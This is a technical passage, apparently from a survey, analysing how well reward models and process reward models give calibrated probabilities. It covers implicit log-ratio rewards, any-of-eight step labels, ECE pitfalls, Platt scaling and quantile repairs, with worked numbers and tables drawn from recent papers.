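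To see what a partial sum of log-ratios means, start from the probability that the policy begins with a given piece of text. It is the sum of the policy's probabilities for all complete responses that begin that way. Each of those probabilities is the reference model's probability times e^(r/β), where r is the total log-ratio reward of the response. Dividing by the reference model's probability for the same piece of text gives

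partial sum = β ln E[e^(r/β)],

where the average runs over the ways in which the reference model might finish the response. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove this identity and build on it. A developer can train on whole responses, read off the partial sums and have a process reward model without paying for any step labels.

The partial sum is an exponential average of the outcome reward, in which high rewards count for more than low ones, so calling it an exact expectation is misleading. The identity holds for any two language models, trained or not, because r is defined as their log-ratio, so it can't show that r has anything to do with correct answers.

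If training works perfectly and the true reward R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the partial sum tracks β ln E[e^(R/β)], sometimes called the soft value of a prefix. The table compares this value with the expected reward, which is the share of the reference model's continuations that succeed.

| Success rate from the prefix | Soft value, β = 1 | Soft value, β = 0.1 | Soft value, β = 0.05 |
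|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.05, which gives a prefix that fails 99 times out of 100 a soft value of 0.77. They prove that the soft value always lies between the average reward and the largest reward, approaching the average as β grows and the largest as β shrinks. They argue that this makes it more accurate than step labels based on the average, which they consider too low, or on the maximum, which they consider too high. But lying between the two doesn't by itself make the value accurate, and at β = 0.05 it is close to the maximum.

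The partial sum also omits a constant, the soft value of the bare prompt. It starts at zero for every prompt, so it equals the soft value of the prefix minus that constant. *GIST* (2026), a paper on selecting training data, contains the same identity in terms of probabilities. For small β, the difference is approximately β times the logarithm of the factor by which the success rate has risen since the start. With β = 0.05, a prefix that raises the success rate from 50% to 90% has a partial sum of 0.03. One that raises it from 1% to 10% has a partial sum of 0.12, even though it will probably fail.

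A developer who knew the prompt's soft value could recover the success rate, but when β is small, the result is sensitive to errors in that value. With β = 0.05, an error of 0.05 in the soft value multiplies the inferred success rate by about 2.7.

### When cross-entropy can't reach the right probability

Yuan and colleagues also train on single responses. They put the total log-ratio through the logistic function and apply the cross-entropy loss, with a label of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This doesn't yield honest probabilities of correctness, even though cross-entropy is strictly proper, because log-ratios can't express the right probabilities.

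If the reference model generates the responses, the ratio π/π_ref averages at most 1, so at most one response in k can have a ratio of k or more. With β = 0.05, a reported probability above 0.6 requires a ratio above 3,300, so at most one new response in 3,300 can receive one, even if every response is correct. On a small training set, the model can exceed this limit by memorizing particular responses, each of which has a tiny probability under the reference model. DPO's preference probabilities don't have this limit because they depend on the difference between two log-ratios for the same prompt, which can grow without bound as the model lowers the probability of the rejected response.

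The published tests measure ranking, so they provide little evidence about what token-level and step-level rewards estimate. In the main test, a reward model picks the best of several solutions to a mathematics problem, and the log-ratio models beat a reimplementation of a standard step-labelling method while using less than 1/38 of its training data. But Yuan and colleagues found that a model that had already gone through preference training lost little or no accuracy when they left out the reference model. Without the reference model, the partial sum is just the log-probability of the text, and the formula for the soft value no longer applies. Good selection therefore isn't evidence that the partial sums are soft values.

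The evidence that individual tokens get the right credit is also limited. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry level to management. The DPO model's token rewards identified both errors. The researchers present this as a qualitative observation and call for larger studies.

### Later work on log-ratio rewards

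Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the token credits "weakly identified" in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*. This is compatible with the earlier argument that log-ratios are unique, because that argument applies when the total for every possible response is known. Real training data cover very few of the possible responses, and many ways of dividing credit among tokens fit those few equally well.

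Their remedy is to train directly on prefixes, labeling every prefix of a sampled solution by whether that solution eventually reached the correct answer. A wrong step can get a label of 1 if the solution later recovered. Each label is a single random outcome whose average is the success rate from that prefix, so a strictly proper loss would elicit that rate, just as it elicits p from single votes.

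The ProcessBench benchmark tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a math solution or report that there is none. Its score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, this approach scored 39.1, compared with 27.8 for DPO log-ratios and 25.4 for the cross-entropy version.

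The final objective doesn't yield quite honest probabilities, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They balance the data between successes and failures, which changes the base rate, and they add a margin, which exaggerates success rates that are above one half, just as it exaggerates majorities among annotators.

The same design could produce a real preference probability for an unfinished response, though Gao and colleagues don't try it. This would mean completing each response, asking a random annotator to compare it with a fixed reference response, and using the vote as the label for every prefix. Under the log loss, the optimal score for a prefix is the probability that an annotator will prefer the finished response to the reference. Interpreting that probability would require stating the population of annotators and the policy that completes the responses.

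Two other papers use only preference data, but they aim to improve policies rather than produce usable probabilities. *TokenRatio* (2026) compares individual tokens of the winning and losing responses. Once the responses diverge, the two tokens follow different prefixes, so the prefix values no longer cancel. One version therefore weights the comparison by the exponentiated soft value of the losing prefix divided by that of the winning prefix. If the winning prefix has the higher value, the weight is below 1, so the next token gets less credit for what came before it.

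*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the token rewards of one DPO model to guide another round of training. It multiplies each token's log-ratio by a factor that depends on the earlier model's reward for that token. The loss is still a log loss on the difference between the two responses' weighted totals, so those totals can give an honest preference probability, but the new policy's plain log-ratios can't. The paper reports win-rate gains of up to 7.5 points on one benchmark, but no calibration results.

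### Step labels from sampled continuations

Process reward models for mathematics usually give each step an explicit score, but developers disagree about what it should mean. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some treat the score as the probability that the step itself is correct, while others treat it as the probability that the solution will eventually reach the correct answer. Neither is a preference probability, because both concern correctness, which an answer key or an expert can settle.

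The cheapest labels measure eventual success. A language model writes N continuations from the end of a step, a program counts the K that reach the right answer, and the reward model trains on the share K/N with the loss

−(K/N) ln q − (1 − K/N) ln(1 − q).

K/N averages to the true success rate, so the reward model's optimal prediction is that rate, for the same reason that vote shares are harmless as soft labels. The rate depends on the model that wrote the continuations. A strong model may finish correctly 80% of the time from a point where a weak one does so 30% of the time, and a reward model trained on the strong model's attempts should report 0.8.

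Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error accordingly:

score − rate for the new policy = (score − rate for the labelling policy) + (rate for the labelling policy − rate for the new policy).

They call the first part reward-model uncertainty and the second policy uncertainty. The second is better understood as a mismatch between policies. Even if the reward model were completely certain and perfectly calibrated for the policy that produced its labels, its estimates could still be 50 points too high for another policy.

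In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to the loss. They argue that it treats a noisy share as the true probability, and they want the label to remain a count. But the ordinary loss already treats the label as a count, because a share weighted by N is equivalent to N separate outcomes, as with votes.

BetaPRM predicts a mean μ and a concentration κ, which together describe a spread of possible success rates. Suppose the model can't distinguish between a group of prefixes, each with N = 16 continuations, of which K succeed. If every prefix succeeds half the time, K is usually near 8 and a high κ fits best. If half the prefixes always succeed and half never do, K is always 0 or 16 and a κ near zero fits best. An ordinary process reward model would predict 0.5 in both cases. κ therefore measures epistemic uncertainty, but only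 because each prefix has several continuations. With N = 1, κ drops out of the likelihood.

BetaPRM's training also includes a penalty equal to κ times the gap between μ and the observed share. This penalty makes κ too low even when μ is exactly right, because the share observed in 16 attempts differs from a true rate of 0.5 by about 0.1 on average.

### Marking a step good if any continuation succeeds

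Many developers turn the count of successful continuations into a hard label. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) samples eight continuations and marks the step as correct if at least one succeeds. If each continuation succeeds with probability s, the label is positive with probability 1 − (1 − s)⁸.

| True success rate | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
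|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one of eight succeeds | 8% | 34% | 57% | 83% | 99.6% |

A reward model trained on these labels with a strictly proper loss should output 0.83 when the success rate is 0.2. As with majority votes, a developer who knows the rule can recover low success rates from the outputs, but when the success rate is above one half, almost every output is close to 1.

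Zhang and colleagues compared these hard labels with soft ones, using cross-entropy for the hard labels and squared error for the soft ones. Before they cleaned the data, the two models had the same F1 on ProcessBench, 40.2. They then had a language model locate the first error in each of 3 million solutions and kept the half or so where its answer matched the location estimated from the continuations. On the cleaned data, the hard labels did much better. Performance fell as they raised the threshold for a positive label.

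The most distorted labels did best on ProcessBench, which tests whether a step is correct. A flawless first step on a very hard problem might lead to the right answer only 20% of the time. Labeling that step 0.83 instead of 0.2 is better for training a model to recognize correct steps, but much worse for training one to predict success. None of these tests measured how well the models predict success.

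The difference between the two targets also shows up when Zhang and colleagues vary the source of the labels.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy when choosing the best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The rankings are reversed. A model learns to find mistakes from human labels and to predict final answers from continuations. The differences in the last column are small, though, and majority voting among the eight solutions scored 66.2%, higher than any of the three.

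An experiment in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) gives a sense of the gap between whether a step is correct and how often it leads to the right answer. A judge flagged the first wrong step in each of 800 failed solutions. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy then retried each problem four times from just before the flagged step and four times from just after it. It succeeded 13.3% of the time from before the step and 6.9% from after it. For a randomly chosen step, the figures were 9.1% and 9.7%. So the flagged steps do seem to be real errors, but the policy rarely reached the right answer even from correct work, and it sometimes did from wrong work. If every prefix had exactly the average success rates for flagged steps, the any-of-eight rule, which marks a step as good if any of eight attempts from it succeeds, would mark 44% of the wrong steps as good and 32% of the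 correct starting points as bad.

The meaning of a score also determines how to combine scores. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with a score of 0.8. If 0.8 is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were, the whole solution is correct with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If it is the chance of eventual success, the scores shouldn't be multiplied, and the chance of success is just the last score, 0.8. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the last score worked best for models trained on continuations, and the product or the minimum worked better for models trained on human or judge labels.

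### How well step scores predict success

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested how well process reward models predict success, mainly using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the smaller of two models released by Zhang and colleagues. They estimated the true success rates by having six language models write solutions, then having each model continue its own unfinished solutions many times. The table gives ECE for four of the six, before and after a repair, on MATH500 and on harder AIME competition problems.

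| Model writing the solutions | ECE on MATH500 | ECE on AIME | Correct on AIME in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.236 → 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.237 → 0.152 | 0.284 → 0.078 | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.355 → 0.098 | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 7 billion | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.508 → 0.069 | 14.1% |

The errors before the repair are mostly overestimates. Park and colleagues note that the reward model has no information about which policy will finish the solution, so one score can't be right for all six policies. The labels are probably an equally important cause. Zhang and colleagues trained this reward model on the any-of-eight rule and then filtered the labels for step correctness, so its optimal output was never the success rate. The resulting distortion is toward overestimation, which matches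 what Park and colleagues observed.

Overestimates cause problems when a developer uses the scores to decide how many solutions to sample. To have a 99% chance of at least one correct solution, a policy needs 44 attempts at a success rate of 0.1 but only 7 at a rate of 0.5. If the reward model's score is 0.5 when the true rate is 0.1, sampling would stop after 7 attempts, with a 52% chance of success. On MATH500, the uncorrected scores led to even fewer attempts, about one per problem, and the smallest Llama model got 23% right. With corrected scores it got 46% right using 64% of the full budget of 64 attempts per problem, compared with 48% using the full budget.

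Temperature scaling and similar corrections helped with weak models whose scores were uniformly too high but generally failed on AIME. Park and colleagues instead replaced the reward model's final layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% points, and trained it on continuations for 500 problems. The low quantile gives a deliberately low estimate because a developer who sets a sampling budget wastes some computation by underestimating the success rate but can miss the correct answer by overestimating it.

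The table uses the middle quantile, which is the median success rate rather than the expected one. If the model can't distinguish between two groups of prefixes, 60% that never succeed and 40% that succeed 90% of the time, the median is 0 while the average is 0.36. With only one continuation per prefix, the loss for the median would be proportional to the absolute error on a yes-or-no outcome, which pushes every estimate to 0 or 1.

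The AIME results look better than they are because a model could get a low ECE there by reporting 0 for every prefix. Its ECE would equal the average success rate. If prefixes succeed about as often as whole attempts, that is roughly 0.004 for the smallest Llama model and 0.03 for the larger one, no worse than the ECE after the repair. ECE therefore can't show whether the repair did more on AIME than lower every estimate. The MATH500 results are more convincing, because most of these models solve a large share of those problems.

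Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, fix a flaw in this repair. Separately trained quantiles can cross, so that the 90% point falls below the 50% point. They use optimal transport, a method for mapping one distribution onto another, to learn a single curve that never decreases, from which a developer can read any quantile. For reward models that already rank solutions well, they report substantially better calibration than with the earlier repair. But they compare the average of their own curve with the median of the older method, so part of the gain may come from the average being the right summary to report.

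### A repair that leans towards low scores

Qiao and colleagues attach several scoring heads to one network and train each with cross-entropy. A second network, trained on held-out counts, learns how much weight to give each head for a given prefix. A final step shifts weight towards the heads with the lowest scores. Suppose two equally weighted heads output 0.8 and 0.4. Their plain average is 0.6, but with a moderately strong shift (a temperature of 0.2 in their formula) the final score is 0.45.

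The method was tested on problems with images, using 16 continuations per prefix from an 8-billion-parameter model. The squared error is measured against the share of continuations that succeeded.

| Reward model | ECE | Squared error | Squared error from overestimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | 0.257 | 0.209 | 0.195 |
| BetaPRM | 0.286 | 0.225 | 0.215 |
| Qiao and colleagues' method | 0.186 | 0.173 | 0.148 |

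Nearly all of the standard model's error comes from overestimates, so shifting the scores down was bound to help. But the size of the shift depends on how much the heads disagree, which isn't closely connected to how much weaker the new policy is, and the error depends on that weakness. If every head gave 0.8, the reported score would stay at 0.8 however weak the policy was. Even the best model in the table is typically off by about 42 percentage points, and sampling noise in 16 continuations accounts for at most 12 or 13.

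BetaPRM had the worst calibration of the three, but when picking the best of 16 solutions, it chose a correct one 55.7% of the time, against 55.0% for the standard model.

### How well step scores predict correctness

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration against the other target, whether each step is correct. They used ProcessBench, which contains 16,548 steps that humans have labelled as correct or incorrect. Their judge is a 26-billion-parameter language model with an output layer for choosing among options. They compared it with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and with an ordinary judge that uses the same language model but takes its scores from next-token probabilities. The calibrated versions use Platt scaling fitted on 100 labelled solutions.

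| Step probabilities | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, uncalibrated | 0.211 | 0.122 |
| Ordinary judge, calibrated | 0.015 | 0.058 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, calibrated | 0.012 | 0.051 |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge, uncalibrated | 0.073 | 0.051 |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge, calibrated | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The reward model that was very overconfident about success is almost perfectly calibrated here. The two studies use different problems, and this version used 100 labelled solutions. But Park and colleagues also tried simple rescaling, and it wasn't enough on AIME. A two-parameter correction works much better when the score already measures roughly the right quantity.

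After calibration, the three ECEs are within 0.004 of one another, but the models' Brier scores still differ. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge had a lower Brier score than the process reward model in all 20 random splits of the data, even though the judge was never trained on step labels.

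## How well calibrated reward models are in tests

Researchers can check a reward model's calibration even if each held-out pair has only one vote. The result depends on how they arrange the pairs and what the labels record. Most published tests use benchmarks with a designated correct response, so a low expected calibration error on them is weak evidence of honest preference probabilities.

### Counting each pair in both orders

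Preference datasets usually store the winner first. If a tester compares the model's probability that the first response wins with the label, every label is 1, and so is the observed frequency in every bin. The ECE is then the average of 1 − q, where q is the probability the model gave to the recorded winner. This is the absolute error, an improper score that favors exaggerated probabilities.

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A on every pair, and an honest model reports 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The gap is 0.3 in the 70% of records where A comes first and 0.7 in the 30% where B does. The ECE is the weighted average of these gaps, 0.42. A model that always gives A a probability of 1 gets a better score, 0.30.

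Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, describe a version of this problem in which only reports of 0 or 1 can achieve zero error. They address it by entering each pair twice, once with the winner first, labeled 1, and once with the loser first, labeled 0. In the example, 70% of the reports of 0.7 then have a label of 1, as do 30% of the reports of 0.3.

| Report for the response that 70% prefer | ECE, winner always first | ECE, both orders |
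|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Another method takes the larger of the two probabilities as the model's confidence and checks how often the favored response won. Shen and colleagues note that this gives the same overall ECE. That depends on the two probabilities adding up to 1, which they always do in a Bradley-Terry model but may not with a judge that reads both responses together.

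Counting each pair of responses in both orders makes the plot of observed frequency against reported probability symmetric about its center. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, notes that overconfidence then appears as a curve flatter than the diagonal, and underconfidence as an S shape.

The duplicates add no information, so the sampling noise is the same as with the original pairs alone. With 1,000 pairs spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.02 by chance.

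### Benchmarks with a correct answer

Suppose a benchmark consists of pairs in which A is right and B contains a mistake convincing enough that 30% of annotators prefer B. The benchmark always labels A the winner. An honest model that gives A a probability of 0.7 has an ECE of 0.30 on these pairs, while a model that gives A a probability of 1 has an ECE of 0.

A low ECE on such a benchmark means the model's confidence matches how often it picks the designated response. This is useful to a developer who wants correct answers, but it doesn't show what share of people would prefer the response. The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model's ECE, which was calculated from quality labels, has the same limitation.

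### Early tests

One of the earliest tests used human preferences. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) plotted how often people preferred the higher-scored response at each score difference, and compared the result with the curve for perfect calibration. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, but those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident.

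When a model is uniformly underconfident, multiplying all its score differences by the same factor above 1 would lower the log loss, so the mixed model had probably not reached its optimum on those pairs. The researchers trusted the probabilities only on data similar to the training set.

Reward models can be poorly calibrated even on prompts and responses from the training distribution. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) reports an accuracy of 72.3% and an ECE of 14.5% on such data. If all of that error were overconfidence, the model's average confidence would have been about 87%.

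To study the effect of wrong training labels, Shen and colleagues flipped labels at random in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses, flipping 30% of the labels cut the ECE on RewardBench from 0.183 to 0.086. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model trained on that dataset kept 93.6% of its peak accuracy on the dataset's own evaluation set.

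Flipped labels can improve calibration because they pull the optimal report toward 0.5. With 30% flips, the optimal report is 0.3 + 0.4p, which always lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A model that was too confident on unfamiliar pairs becomes less confident, and its ECE falls. But the optimal report is now further from the true probability. For a pair with p = 0.7, it is 0.58. With 50% flips, the optimal report is 0.5 for every pair, which gives an ECE of zero and no information about any of them.

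The probabilities moved towards 0.5 faster for models trained on Anthropic's dataset and on Chatbot Arena votes. Shen and colleagues suggest that the labels in Anthropic's dataset may have contained more noise to begin with. Real disagreement among annotators would produce the same pattern, and one vote per pair isn't enough to tell noise from disagreement.

### Models selected for good calibration

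The more recent *RewardUQ* tests ordinary preference probabilities as well as uncertainty bounds for four methods. Two train an ensemble of reward models that share most of their weights, one repeatedly switches off random parts of a DPO model, and one puts a probability distribution over the weights of the final layer. In each case, the preference probability is the logistic function of the difference between the two responses' average scores.

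The researchers trained reward models on about 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs and tried many settings for each method. They kept only settings with an expected calibration error below 0.05 on about 1,000 validation pairs and a small error in the uncertainty bounds. From these, they chose the ones with the best ranking score, which rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident mistakes. They then tested the chosen models on RewardBench, counting each pair in both orders.

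In the close comparison of Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, every method had an ECE below 0.1. ECE was also typically below 0.1 across a wider range of base models and two other training datasets. The researchers calculated ECE separately for each of RewardBench's four categories and averaged the results, so overconfidence about safety couldn't cancel out underconfidence about reasoning.

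These figures show that reward models trained with the log loss can be reasonably well calibrated on an unfamiliar benchmark without a correction fitted to it. They don't show how a typical reward model would do, because the selection removed badly calibrated settings. The validation labels came from AI ratings and the test labels from designated winners, so neither dataset contains vote shares from people.

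The smaller models mostly gave probabilities near 0.5, and their more extreme probabilities were slightly overconfident. Larger models brought diminishing gains in the ranking score, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence.

When the members of an ensemble disagree, averaging their scores usually produces a more extreme probability than averaging their probabilities. For example, if half the members give a score difference of 3 and the other half −1, averaging the scores gives a probability of 0.73, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.61.

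### Calibration and accuracy on a leaderboard

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested Bradley-Terry models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. In the categories they used, each prompt has four responses, one of them correct. They left out a category that allows several correct answers, and two models trained with a different kind of loss.

To compare four responses, they used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer lists. The probability that a response is the best is its strength divided by the sum of all four strengths. They pooled these probabilities over all prompts and positions, sorted them into ten bins of equal width, and computed the expected calibration error (ECE).

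Better-calibrated models also tended to score higher on the leaderboard. Thies and colleagues compared the ranking by ECE with the rankings in individual categories. The rankings matched most closely for Safety and for Focus, which tests whether a model notices off-topic responses, and least closely for Math and for following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that quality is more gradual in Safety and Focus, whereas one small error can ruin a mathematical answer, so confidence predicts correctness less well in Math.

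They conclude that calibration measures something beyond accuracy, because the two rankings don't match perfectly. But some of the match may come from how ECE is calculated. If a model always gives its top-ranked response a probability of 1 and the others 0, its ECE in this test is exactly half its error rate, or 0.10 at 80% accuracy and 0.05 at 90%. If every model on a leaderboard did this, ECE and accuracy would be perfectly correlated, even though none of the models would give useful probabilities.

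The four-way test also makes an assumption that pairwise training doesn't. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, and the other two responses are near-copies of B. A model with strengths of 7 for A and 3 for each of the others correctly gives A about a 70% chance of winning each pairwise comparison. Plackett-Luce gives A a 7/16 = 44% chance of being the favorite of the four, even though about 70% of people would still choose it. Thies and colleagues prove that, in general, calibration on small subsets of responses, such as pairs, doesn't imply calibration on the top choices, or vice versa.

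The appendix also gives the formula as one reward score divided by the sum of all four. This is correct only if "score" means the strength e^r. With raw Bradley-Terry scores, adding a constant to all four would change the probabilities, and negative scores could give probabilities below 0 or above 1.

### A low error after recalibration

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.76%, one of the lowest published for a reward model. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 186,000 user reactions from real chatbot conversations rather than on preference pairs. A language model sorted the reactions into four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. Each reward model learned to predict the probability that a reaction falls above each of the three boundaries between levels, and its score is the expected level,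 from 1 to 4.

As with the helpfulness ratings, the difference between two expected levels doesn't determine how people would vote. So the researchers applied Platt scaling to the score margins on RM-Bench Normal, a set of pairs with designated winners. They fitted the scaling's two parameters on half of the data and measured the ECE on the other half. ArmoRM, an older 8-billion-parameter reward model, had an ECE of 8.81%.

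The fit makes sense only if the margin is the absolute difference between the scores and the label records whether the model ranked the pair correctly. If the margin were always the winner's score minus the loser's, every label would be 1, and the best fit would give every pair a probability of 1.

The 2.76% ECE therefore measures the reward model together with a correction fitted on the same benchmark. Assigning every pair a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy would also give an ECE near zero. Accuracy rose to 87% on about half the pairs, those with a margin above 0.2, which is better evidence that the margins are informative. Since overall accuracy was 77–78%, it must have been a little below 70% on the rest.

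The comparison with ArmoRM doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the two models also differ in their training data and base model.

### Reading one score as a probability

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a popular reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. They applied the logistic function to its score for a single response and treated the result as the probability that the response was correct. On answers from the PPE benchmark, this probability averaged 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.455.

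The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't train a single score to represent a probability, so this result isn't evidence of extreme overconfidence. Subtracting the same constant from all of the model's scores could bring the average down to 0.47 without changing any of its preference probabilities. Nearly all of the ECE comes from the gap between the two averages, so it provides almost no information about calibration on pairs.

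After Platt scaling on 100 labels, the same reward model had much lower errors, both on single answers and when choosing between responses.

| Task | Accuracy | ECE after fitting on 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one answer is correct (PPE) | 66.8% | 0.073 |
| Choosing between responses, JudgeBench | 74.4% | 0.063 |
| Choosing between responses, RM-Bench | 95.1% | 0.022 |
| Choosing the best response, RewardBench 2 | 89.4% | 0.030 |

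The scores were still not very informative about single answers. The Brier score on PPE was 0.217 after the fit, compared with 0.249 for always predicting 0.47. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge, which assesses correctness directly, reached 0.184 with the same number of labels.

### Recalibration or a new objective

Recalibration can undo any distortion that is a strictly increasing function of the score difference, if there are enough held-out votes to learn the function. It can't restore information missing from the scores.

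The correction can be more flexible than Platt scaling. *Isotonic regression*, which Park and colleagues used as a baseline for step-level rewards, fits a step function that never decreases. It assumes nothing else about the shape of the curve, but needs more labels. Histogram binning is simpler, and replaces every reported probability in a bin with the frequency observed in that bin. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) used it to correct the probabilities of open reward models, fitting it on half of each dataset, and the corrected probabilities matched the recorded labels better on both datasets shown. An improvement is almost guaranteed on similar data, because histogram binning removes the same gaps that ECE measures.

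An experiment by Agnihotri and Kapoor gives some idea of when retraining a judge's output layer is worth the effort. They compared retraining with Platt scaling on the same labels. On PPE, with 1,600 labels, the Brier score hardly differed (0.179 with Platt scaling and 0.178 with retraining). On RewardBench 2, with 400 labels, retraining lowered it from 0.212 to 0.185. Platt scaling's two parameters were enough on PPE, where the judge already answered the question being tested, but not on RewardBench 2, where it had to choose the best response.

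Changing the objective has a clearer advantage if it makes the scores more informative. For example, the judges that Li and colleagues trained with a Brier reward predicted vote shares better than temperature scaling did, though only slightly better on one of the two base models. A fair test would use the same base model and votes for every objective, recalibrate each result the same way, and compare Brier scores on new votes.

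### When the prompts or responses change

A correction that improves calibration on one kind of prompt can worsen it on another. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted Platt scaling on 1,024 answers to mathematics problems and applied it to four other domains, both for their own judge and for an ordinary judge that uses next-token probabilities from the same base model. The table shows the ECE before and after scaling.

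| Domain | Their judge | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.096 → 0.074 | 0.094 → 0.115 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.086 → 0.075 | 0.199 → 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.118 → 0.088 | 0.100 → 0.110 |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 0.162 → 0.142 | 0.211 → 0.233 |

The correction for their judge was almost entirely a shift of the log-odds and helped everywhere, whereas the correction for the ordinary judge also pulled the log-odds towards zero and hurt everywhere. Even their judge remained overconfident about code. When its uncorrected probability was above 0.9, the program was correct only 74% of the time, perhaps because a judge that can't run the code misses failures on unusual inputs. Refitting on 100 programming labels reduced the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090.

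Calibration depends on difficulty as well as subject. On mathematics problems that a small policy mostly failed, the judge's corrected probabilities averaged 0.28, while 17% of the answers were correct. A change in the base rate would produce an error in this direction, since 36% of the answers were correct in the data used to fit the correction. If only the base rate had changed, the odds on the harder problems should have been multiplied by 0.36, which turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.27.

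Pairwise probabilities avoid this problem. When a tester counts each pair in both orders, exactly half of the labels are 1, whatever the prompts. But the correct probability for a given score difference can still vary with the prompts. A difference of 2 implies a preference probability of 0.88, which might be right for answers to factual questions but too high for poems, where tastes differ more.

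*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* makes a similar point about coding and creative writing. It also says that a correction goes out of date as the policy changes during training, and suggests either recalibrating continually or using an objective designed for calibration. But such an objective would also need fresh data from the changed policy.

### Tests against several human votes

A direct test of honesty would compare the model's probability for each pair with many people's votes on that pair. Few such tests exist. Li and colleagues note that most existing datasets have too few annotators per pair to estimate vote shares reliably, so they used a language model to generate most of their votes. The tests by *RewardUQ*, Thies and colleagues, Peng and colleagues, and Agnihotri and Kapoor all use designated answers or AI ratings.

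Measuring p accurately for a single pair does take many votes. With 100 votes, the standard error is still about 5 percentage points at p = 0.7. But estimating a model's average error over a whole dataset takes only two independent votes per pair. If y₁ and y₂ are the votes of two randomly drawn annotators and q is the model's report, the expected value of

(q − y₁)(q − y₂)

is exactly (q − p)², because the random parts of the two votes are independent and average out.

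Averaging this product over many pairs therefore estimates the mean squared error of the preference probabilities. The earlier model reported 0.7 for every pair, when the true probabilities were 0.9 for half of the pairs and 0.5 for the rest. Its ECE is zero, but its average product would be close to 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 20 percentage points.

The individual products are noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.21 for an honest model at p = 0.7. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.002, small enough to detect a typical error of about 7 points. Wang and colleagues' preference data, with three to five annotators per pair, came close to this scale. The test would need their individual votes, including those on pairs they discarded because the annotators disagreed.

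## What policy training does with the reward numbers

The harm from a miscalibrated reward model depends on how a developer uses its scores. Picking the best of several responses to one prompt only requires the scores to rank them correctly. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from the reference model also uses the size of the score differences. It exponentiates them, so a moderately overstated preference can change the policy a great deal.

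### The best policy under a KL penalty

The derivation of DPO gave the optimal policy for RLHF without proving it. For one prompt, the goal is to maximize the average reward minus a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty with weight β,

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where both sums run over all possible responses y. The optimum given there was

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the first sum turns the objective into

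β ln Z − β · KL(π, π*).

The policy can't affect the first term, and the second is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence. On that reading, an overconfident reward model overstates the evidence. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics and control theory, and notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

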